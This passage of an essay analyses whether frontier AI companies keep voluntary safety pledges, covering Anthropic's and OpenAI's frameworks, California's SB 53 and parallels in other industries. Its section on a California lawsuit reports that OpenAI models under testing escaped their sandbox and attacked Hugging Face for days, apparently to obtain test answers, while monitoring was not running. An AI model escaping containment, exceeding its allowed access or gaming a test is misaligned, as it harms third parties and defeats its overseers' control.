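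The table shows only the companies' interests, but Anthropic's main argument is about the public. Anthropic wrote that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. That is plausible if the other companies would continue at the same speed. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's racing induces other companies to race. If so, they might slow down a little when Anthropic stopped, and a lone pause would do less harm than Anthropic suggests.

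### Is the new policy compatible with Seoul?

The best argument that the new policy is compatible with the Seoul promise starts from the freedom companies kept to set their own thresholds and revise their approach. Anthropic could say that it now judges a model partly by how much danger the model adds to what competitors have already released, and that a model adding little is below its threshold. Anthropic also published its reasons at length. The new policy leaves the company free to stop, so it doesn't prevent Anthropic from keeping the Seoul promise.

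However, the Seoul promise contains no exception for competitors. In version 3.0, Anthropic sets out a procedure for going ahead even if it finds that AI systems like its own are creating high risk across the industry. It must compare itself with its rivals, explain the benefits of continuing and describe its efforts to persuade governments to act. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must approve the report. These are reasonable checks on a difficult decision, but they let Anthropic continue when the Seoul promise was to stop.

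The second argument is stronger. If a company can remove the duty to stop by explaining itself, the Seoul clause requires it only to stop or publish its reasons for not stopping, a promise too weak to have needed a summit. But adopting a policy that permits a breach does not itself break the Seoul promise. Anthropic would break it by developing or deploying a model whose risks it could not bring below its threshold, and there is no public proof that it has done so. Its risk reports must now discuss whether it has crossed the thresholds it recommends for the industry, so the company might one day publish that proof itself.

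### What the policy did in 2026

In its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to be severely and pervasively misaligned (pursuing goals their developers did not intend) without anyone having noticed. But if they were misaligned in this way, the company considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

The goals on Anthropic's public list are not binding, but the company has met several of them. One was to develop an internal method of finding ways around its filters that worked at least as well as its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* dates its completion to 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic chose goals it thought it could reach, so meeting them shows less than meeting goals set by somebody else would.

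METR, an outside group with access to internal data, judged that Anthropic's August report had understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. In its assessment of 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up. The public therefore cannot check much of METR's reasoning.

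Five days later, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In a document dated the day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, but a finding about future models may not trigger an outside review, which the policy automatically requires only when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold.

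Williams and Freund note that this threshold began as the higher of the old policy's two thresholds for AI research. Less than nine months after withdrawing the promise, Anthropic had therefore reached roughly the point where the old policy might have required it to stop. Whether the policy would have required this depends on how good Anthropic's safeguards were, which outsiders can't judge.

On 30 November, Amodei then announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives his explanation: Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security "than we had at that time", and moved the start from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in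 new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports him as saying that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

This delay was much like what the company had promised in 2023, but it came after Anthropic had withdrawn the promise. The old pledge can't explain much of the delay, unless it shaped what Anthropic's staff and leaders expected of themselves. The delay also weakens the claim that a company in a close race cannot pause alone without hurting its business, at least for six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had completed a record stock market listing less than two weeks earlier, raising $81 billion, and that its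 shares rose on news of the delay. Share prices move for many reasons, and investors might react very differently to a pause of a year.

### Two promises by OpenAI

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI reserved the right in its Preparedness Framework to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Like Anthropic's footnote of October 2024, the clause lets the company depart from its own requirements if another developer is careless.

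An earlier OpenAI promise failed more quietly. In July 2023, two weeks before the White House ceremony, the company said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to a new team that would spend four years working on how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Fortune reported that month that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing the 20%.

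OpenAI's promise covered only computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount became a smaller share of its total as the company grew. OpenAI still did not keep the promise. The promise included a clear number, but only people inside the company could see how it allocated its chips. Outsiders learned of the failure from departing staff and the press, whereas Anthropic announced its own change and published the new text. Anthropic's approach is better for the public, although neither company kept its original promise.

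### Asking for a law

Williams and Freund argued in early 2026 that if competition makes the promise to pause impossible to keep, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic (2026) did so in June, proposing that developers publish safety frameworks and produce a risk report at least every six months. The proposal would have made the company's own new practice a general rule without slowing anyone down.

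By September, Amodei (2026) had gone further, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly. Anthropic committed itself to one of the plan's three steps, giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The other two, rules on the pace of AI in democratic countries and coordination with China, needed governments to act.

Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the promise on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Amodei also wanted an exemption from American competition law so that companies could coordinate, because rivals who agree to limit what they produce may be breaking that law. If he is right about this risk, the companies can't safely reach the best outcome in the payoff table by private agreement.

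Altman at first sounded more willing to act alone. Three days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman called on 30 November for limits on how far AI's intelligence can exceed people's.

These appeals may also serve the companies' interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Limits on the pace of development could help Anthropic stay ahead, but they would also restrain it. Amodei's proposals would give governments powers over Anthropic that the company could not remove by changing its own policies.

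Anthropic promises less on its own than it wants a law to require, most clearly in its proposed waiting periods. It now promises to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes an equivalent legal wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, so the voluntary wait is roughly a fifth as long. Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", but adds in brackets that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". That promise has no exception for competitors and no threshold or test.

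Amodei also wants the law to cover what Anthropic no longer promises to do on its own. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes a proposal for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match. The proposal is close to the rule Anthropic set for itself in 2023, except that it would apply to every frontier developer and Anthropic could not rewrite it.

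## When the law holds a company to its public statements

Amodei wants a new law, but several existing laws already penalise companies for what they say in public. Most of these laws punish false statements rather than broken promises. A company that sincerely promises to test its next model and later changes its mind has often done nothing illegal, but one that falsely claims to be testing its models now may face serious penalties.

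### Why a pledge is rarely a contract

In American law, a contract requires each side to give or promise something in exchange for something from the other. Its terms must also be clear enough for a court to recognise a breach. The governments at Seoul promised the companies nothing in return for their safety frameworks, and a judge would have trouble enforcing a duty to act "as appropriate". Calling the commitments voluntary also suggests that nobody meant to create a legal duty.

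Courts can sometimes enforce a promise that was given for nothing in return, if someone reasonably relied on it and lost out as a result. An engineer who turned down a better-paid job because of Anthropic's promise to pause might try this argument. It would probably fail, because the policy containing the promise included a procedure for changing the policy.

OpenAI has made one set of safety promises that does resemble a contract, with terms that no summit pledge has. In 2025 it wanted to restructure its business, and it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records that Rob Bonta, the attorney general, agreed not to object. In return, OpenAI agreed that its directors would consider only its mission, and not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. It also agreed that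 a committee of its nonprofit parent could halt the release of a model. The memorandum names the court that would settle any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. The testimony appears in a September review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups critical of the restructuring. But the committee already had this authority before the agreement, so OpenAI might have delayed the models anyway.

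### Laws against misleading the public

A pledge that is not a contract can still expose a company to penalties under other laws:

| Law | Who can sue | What they must prove | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | An order to stop, then over $50,000 for each violation of the order |
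| California's Unfair Competition Law | The attorney general, local prosecutors, people who lost money | That the public was likely to be deceived | Court orders, repayment and, in government suits, up to $2,500 per violation |
| Federal rule against securities fraud | The Securities and Exchange Commission, investors | An important false statement, made knowingly or recklessly; investors must also show that they relied on it and lost money | Fines, damages |
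| Federal law on share offerings | People who bought the new shares | An important false statement or omission in the offering document | The shares' loss of value |
| California's SB 53 | The attorney general | That a large developer did not publish or follow its safety framework, or misled people about it | Up to $1 million per violation |

The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. In 2012 it settled a case against Facebook over claims that the company had broken its privacy promises to users. Facebook had made those promises voluntarily, but the settlement put it under a legal order. The FTC later accused Facebook of violating that order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

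Under California's law, the penalty depends on what a court counts as one violation. The maximum is $2.5 million if the court counts 1,000 misleading statements, and $2.5 billion if it counts a million misled customers.

A company might argue that a speech at a summit is political speech, which the US Constitution protects much more strongly than advertising. Nike tried a similar defence after a Californian sued over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled that the statements could count as commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to people who might buy its shoes. Nike settled before any court decided whether the claims were false.

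The wording of a pledge matters more than where the company makes it. Suppose a chief executive makes three statements at a White House ceremony:

- "Safety is at the heart of everything we do."
- "Next year, outside experts will test every model before we release it."
- "Our monitoring software already runs during every test."

Nobody can disprove the claim about the heart of the company, and courts usually dismiss such vague praise as "puffery". The promise about outside experts would be deceptive if the company never intended to hire any, but proving that would probably take internal emails or a witness. The claim about monitoring is false from the start if staff switch the software off during some tests.

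Pledges at political events mostly consist of vague praise and promises about the future, so deception law is a poor tool for enforcing them. It applies better to what companies publish afterwards. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* web page, for example, lists the Seoul commitments among others and describes what the company does about each subject. A false description there would misstate present practice. Besides informing the public, the progress reports that Wang and colleagues recommended would therefore turn promises into factual claims that a prosecutor could test.

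### Statements to investors

Securities law also disregards vague praise, such as a claim that a company "cares about safety", because no sensible investor would buy shares on that basis. It gives forecasts extra protection. Since 1995, a listed company has generally been safe from investors' suits over a wrong forecast if it labelled the statement as a forecast and warned of the specific things that could go wrong. Even without a proper warning, investors have to prove that the company knew the forecast was false. A statement that a company "intends to invest" a sum over four years, like the one about Stargate, is the kind of statement this rule protects.

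The law is much stricter for a company selling shares to the public for the first time. The protection for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings, and buyers of the new shares do not have to prove that the company knew a statement in the offering document was false. Suppose a company raises $80 billion, about as much as Anthropic did in November 2026, and its offering document wrongly states that outsiders tested all its models. If the shares fall by 10% when the truth comes out, the buyers could claim up to $8 billion, or 8,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

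In its filing that month, Anthropic announced that it had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Whatever its reasons for disclosing this, leaving it out would have been risky, because buyers of its shares could later have claimed that the omission was important. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI is reportedly planning to list in 2027 or earlier, so it will probably face the same rules soon.

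Securities law protects investors, whose interests can differ from the public's. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* suggests that shareholders could sue if a security breach lowered a company's value. But if a company skips a promised safety test, releases its model early and sees its shares rise, its shareholders have lost nothing, so they have no claim for damages.

### Laws that require a safety framework

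SB 53 comes closest to making a safety pledge binding. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to AI developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and describe how they protect their models from theft (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Developers must also follow the framework and may not make misleading statements about whether they do.

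This lets California's attorney general penalise a company for departing from its own framework, which nobody could do after Seoul. But the company still decides what goes into the framework, and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also has a defence if a misleading statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers, and far less for OpenAI or Google.

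Three other sets of rules resemble SB 53:

- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish frameworks, and it gives them 72 hours to report serious incidents, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
- **Illinois's SB 315** will require independent audits every year from 2028, the first state law to do so, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could find breaches that outsiders can't see.
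- **The EU's code of practice** is a voluntary text that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties apply whether or not they sign, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Of the fines discussed here, only the European ones rise with a company's turnover. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, 3% is $600 million.

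### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, meaning it might help someone do serious damage through hacking.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had then broken its own framework and therefore the law. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the group read the framework as requiring extra safeguards for any model at this level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

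OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report it published with the model.

This reply has two problems. First, OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes, while the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks on its own. Second, OpenAI published its clarification at the same time as it released the model that the clarification excused. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the criteria did not look at all ambiguous to him. Even if they were, OpenAI had written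 them and could have fixed them before the release.

California might still have lost. The attorney general would have had to show that the framework required the safeguards, that OpenAI lacked them and, for a charge of misleading the public, that its explanation was unreasonable or in bad faith. A judge might well accept that a company can misread a badly written sentence in its own framework, so vague wording can make a framework hard to enforce even when a statute backs it.

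Bonta's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and the dispute has had no public outcome. In September, Not For Private Gain, whose contributors, Calvin among them, had every reason to mention a penalty, still described the violation only as something "some have claimed". Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project called the allegation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it.

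### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off their usual safety filters and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to have no route to the open internet. The models found a way out and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find answers to the test. About 700 AI agents took part.

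SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this to the state. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the reporting duty covers incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Bonta sued on 16 November under much older and broader laws.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law as one of its two grounds. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also alleges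 that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The other ground is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably endangers or interferes with the community as a whole. California Attorney General Bonta doesn't have to show that OpenAI said anything false to win on this ground. He argues that the testing itself endangers anyone whose computers are connected to the internet. His office argued in its announcement of the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

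Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them, and pay civil penalties. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta, however, alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

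No court has ruled on these allegations. The claim about monitoring looks stronger than most complaints about safety pledges because it concerns what OpenAI was doing at the time. OpenAI has acknowledged that the software it uses to check models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", as quoted by Not For Private Gain. If OpenAI had told the public that it monitored all such tests, this admission would be strong evidence that the statement was false. If it had said only that monitoring was important or that it had "robust" safeguards, it could call the statement puffery.

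OpenAI may also argue that consumer law is the wrong law for this case. MLex (2026), a legal news service, reported in August that some observers thought consumer protection laws might not fit incidents involving products not yet on sale. Bonta can answer that ChatGPT customers heard the assurances too, but he may have to persuade a judge that they cared how OpenAI tested models they had never used. The nuisance claim avoids this problem, but it has much less to do with pledges.

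The complaint cites two grounds on its first page, and neither is the safety terms in the 2025 memorandum. Those terms mainly settle who at OpenAI decides about safety and what they may consider. They don't require monitoring software or a particular kind of sandbox, so the company's public assurances may have given Bonta a stronger basis for the complaint than its signed agreement did.

Other states have used similar arguments about OpenAI's consumer products. In June 2026 Florida sued the company and Altman personally, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that safety is "core to our mission", which on its own is close to puffery. It also cites advertisements assuring parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, a claim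 the state could test against evidence of what happened to teenagers who used it. Boone counts at least eight states with suits over harm from the chatbot. So far, states seem to have sued more over what OpenAI told its customers than over what it promised governments.

### Did voluntary frameworks become the template for law?

There is good evidence that the companies' frameworks shaped the law. Williams and Freund describe them as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European rules. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. The main requirement of SB 53 is also a type of document that companies had invented two years earlier.

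The summits deserve only part of the credit, since legislators could have copied the frameworks that existed before Seoul. But the Seoul deadline seems to have led more companies to publish frameworks. That made it easier to present the law as a record of what companies already did, and harder for a company to call a framework an unreasonable burden.

Legislators copied the document but not its strictest promises. SB 53 has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had earlier written a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Newsom signed SB 53 the next year, after the legislature had softened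 it to overcome industry objections, as KQED reported.

The frameworks may therefore have made a law easier to pass but also weaker. Without them, Newsom might have signed a stricter bill or none at all. Given the different results of the two attempts, it seems more likely that he would have signed none, but this is uncertain.

OpenAI also lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, despite having signed the voluntary commitments. It warned Newsom that small companies could not afford to comply with such rules. In June 2026 it changed course with *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, which called for a national framework based on the states' safety laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws OpenAI wanted to write into federal law. A single national standard would also save OpenAI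 from having to satisfy each state separately.

In August, a month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter by requiring companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve their security throughout development. OpenAI was already paying for such measures, which it said had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules a year earlier. The attack and the money OpenAI had already spent explain OpenAI's change of position better than its promises at Seoul do.

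### Does liability teach companies to promise less?

If breaking a framework can lead to a fine, a careful lawyer will advise the company to put less in it. OpenAI seems to have followed this logic. In May 2026, three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, it published a second framework for legal purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy the "baseline legal requirements" of SB 53 and the EU's code, and the older Preparedness Framework covers practices that go further. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found the legal one weaker in several places:

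| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the most dangerous level | Stop further development | Do not deploy until safeguards reduce the risk enough |
| Outside experts | Work with them on evaluations and safeguards | "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

The gap in the last row matters because the models that attacked Hugging Face were in internal testing. However, the comparison comes from critics, and the legal framework is broader in some ways. For example, it covers manipulation of public opinion as a risk, though OpenAI describes its work on this as exploratory. OpenAI (2026) also says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

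Anthropic made the same split before SB 53 took effect, publishing a compliance framework for the law and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. When announcing this, it praised the law for ensuring that companies could not abandon their commitments "quietly" as competition intensified. About two months later, it openly withdrew its promise to pause. Because the promise was in the voluntary document, the law's rules on following a framework did not prevent the withdrawal.

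Liability probably didn't cause that withdrawal, since Williams and Freund mainly discuss competitive reasons for it. OpenAI's clause about careless competitors dates from April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, so companies were already weakening their promises when nobody could fine them for breaking one.

Meta's response to the EU's code is better evidence. Meta had accepted the Seoul commitments and published a framework, but in July 2025 it refused to sign the code, saying it created legal uncertainties and went beyond the AI Act. Since Meta accepted a promise without penalties but rejected a similar one linked to a law, the penalties probably influenced its decision. However, Meta also objected to the code's content, and other large developers signed it.

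On this evidence, liability has led companies to separate their legal obligations from their voluntary pledges, and to keep the obligations few. It has not clearly made them do less. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some training and testing after judging that its next model, Astra, might have reached the most dangerous level for cyberattacks. The instruction to stop at that level is in OpenAI's voluntary framework, which carries no fine, and not in its legal one. OpenAI may have been reacting mainly to the Hugging Face attack a month earlier, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

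A company can also face legal action over a voluntary document. SB 53 forbids misleading statements in any document about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and Bonta's suit challenges OpenAI's public assurances under general consumer law. If he wins, companies will have a stronger reason to run the monitoring they describe, but also a stronger reason to stop describing it, which costs much less. SB 53 limits how much they can remove, because a large developer has to publish some framework, but they could still delete a sentence about monitoring that no law required them to write.

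## How companies in other industries kept their public pledges

Companies in other industries have been quietly dropping promises for years, and researchers can compare hundreds of firms. The record on AI safety pledges is short, covers a few dozen companies and has no good control group. Studies of climate targets or chemical plants give a better idea of what usually happens after a company announces a pledge, though they can't predict what OpenAI will do.

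### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

Finnair, Finland's national airline, had a target for cutting its emissions by 2020. In 2020, the target was missing from its financial statements and the company had two new ones, for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, traced 1,041 companies with emissions targets ending in 2020. They used the companies' own reports to CDP, the largest collection of corporate climate data. To exclude trivial promises, they kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or of those from the energy it bought. On average, the companies promised to cut these emissions by about 24%.

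They counted a target as failed if the company reported on it to the end but had not met it. They counted it as disappeared if the company stopped reporting on it earlier, without having met it, but still sent CDP its other data.

| Outcome | Companies | Share | Issued a press release on the outcome | Outcome appeared in the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
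| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

Three in five companies reported doing what they had promised, but the study provides little evidence on whether the targets changed what companies did. Companies that set 2020 targets already had better environmental records than others reporting to CDP, so many might have made the same cuts without a target.

Companies replaced some of the disappeared targets with more ambitious ones, but they probably missed others. Jiang and colleagues could calculate the results for companies whose disappeared targets covered total emissions, and 63.2% of these companies would have missed. If that rate held for all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 202 failures went unreported. Adding the 88 reported failures gives 290, or 28% of the sample, more than three times the reported failure rate.

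The companies that missed their targets faced almost no consequences. Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in their share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Neither the pandemic nor the ambition of the targets explained this. Yet media sentiment and ratings had improved significantly when companies first announced the targets, and the companies that failed mostly kept those gains.

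The three failures that reached the news were at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear. Around the time of the articles, Kraft Heinz's shares did 5.8% worse than expected and FedEx's 4.2% worse. Investors may well care about a missed target once they hear of it, though two share prices are little evidence. All three companies had admitted the failure in their own reports, so reporters apparently relied on the companies to tell them. The researchers found reports from 78 of the companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of those companies had acknowledged the miss. Anthropic likewise drew criticism for a change it had published and explained, while OpenAI changed what its Stargate pledge meant without announcing a revision.

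In the earlier model of a company's choices, q is the chance that people recognise a breach. If people could find out only from the press, q for a failed target would be 3 in 88, or 3.4%. A company that could save 50 by missing its target would then have reason to meet it only if it expected a recognised breach to cost it almost 1,500.

Targets disappeared more often in countries that require environmental disclosure or put a price on carbon. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies there face more pressure if they visibly fail, so they prefer to drop the target. Both failures and disappearances were rarer where the press was freer. Countries differ in many other ways, so neither pattern is strong evidence of a cause.

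### Chemical plants and their regulators

Research on the American chemical industry has a comparison group. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of over 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

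Its codes had much in common with AI safety frameworks. For example, they required companies to keep reducing their waste but let each company decide by how much. Members assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member for ignoring the codes but had never done so.

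King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, using emissions reports that federal law requires. Members owned about a third of the plants. The researchers weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size making similar products.

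Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and King and Lenox found no sign that joining made them improve faster. In the simpler analysis members improved more slowly, but when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between individual companies and plants, the gap was too small to rule out chance. They therefore warn against concluding that the programme did harm.

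Over the same period, the whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half. Someone who looked only at members would have seen great progress and might have credited the programme. Readers of Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House signatories could make the same mistake.

Dirtier companies may have joined because membership helped shield them from blame. After an accident, a member could say it had followed accepted industry practice, and the shared standard made it harder for outsiders to tell careful companies from careless ones. Alternatively, members may only have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more honestly.

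King and Lenox contrast this with the nuclear industry, whose safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, is widely cited as a success. The institute had fewer members, and regulation limited competition between them. It could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice gave the commission its private assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who are independent of the industry but can find out what a company is doing.

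Responsible Care eventually became stricter. By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to its reply to the research in The Duke Chronicle (2002). King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in improving the programme. He has an interest in this explanation, but it is plausible. The change took more than ten years and required data that companies could not withhold.

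Regulators can also make a voluntary promise more reliable without enforcing it. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see when plants that committed to police themselves complied better. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and also if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions.

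These two results are compatible. A company that volunteers under threat may mainly want the threat to go away. One that volunteers freely probably intends to do some of the work, and regular inspections keep it from neglecting that work later. Short and Toffel also found that plants with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. If AI companies are similar, pledges will have the least effect on the companies that people are most worried about.

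### The Business Roundtable statement

In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of the heads of large American companies. Since 1997 the group had held that companies exist principally to serve shareholders. The executives now committed to delivering value to all stakeholders, including employees and communities.

The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita read over 600 documents, covering the two years after the statement, from the 128 American public companies that had signed it (ProMarket, 2022). Almost 100 of these companies had updated their governance guidelines, but hardly any changed how they described the company's purpose, and most of the updated guidelines reaffirmed that shareholders come first. Shareholders at 27 companies proposed steps to implement the statement. All 27 companies opposed the proposals, and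 most replied that signing had not required any change.

A company's conduct can change before its documents do, so Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared the conduct of 141 signatories with that of 3,961 other companies. They gave more weight to companies that resembled the signatories in size, profitability and growth. Signatories were 21 percentage points more likely to have broken a federal rule in a given year. The gap was about 14 points for labour violations and 11 for environmental ones, and it was no smaller in 2020 than in 2018. Agencies that rate companies on social responsibility nevertheless scored the signatories higher.

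One or two years is a short time to change a large company, and the pandemic made those years unusual. There is also some evidence in the statement's favour. *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, an empirical study of the signatories, shows that they were slightly more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. This might reflect their values, or the greater pressure on well-known companies to leave.

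The statement contained nothing measurable, so it is a better guide to vague pledges about responsible AI than to the Seoul deadline. Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite earlier work by Bebchuk and Tallarita, who found that almost none of the executives had asked their boards for approval before signing. Executives would normally consult the board before a real change of strategy. By this measure, the board review in the September 2026 AI accord is an improvement, though the provision is loosely worded.

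### Foxconn in Wisconsin

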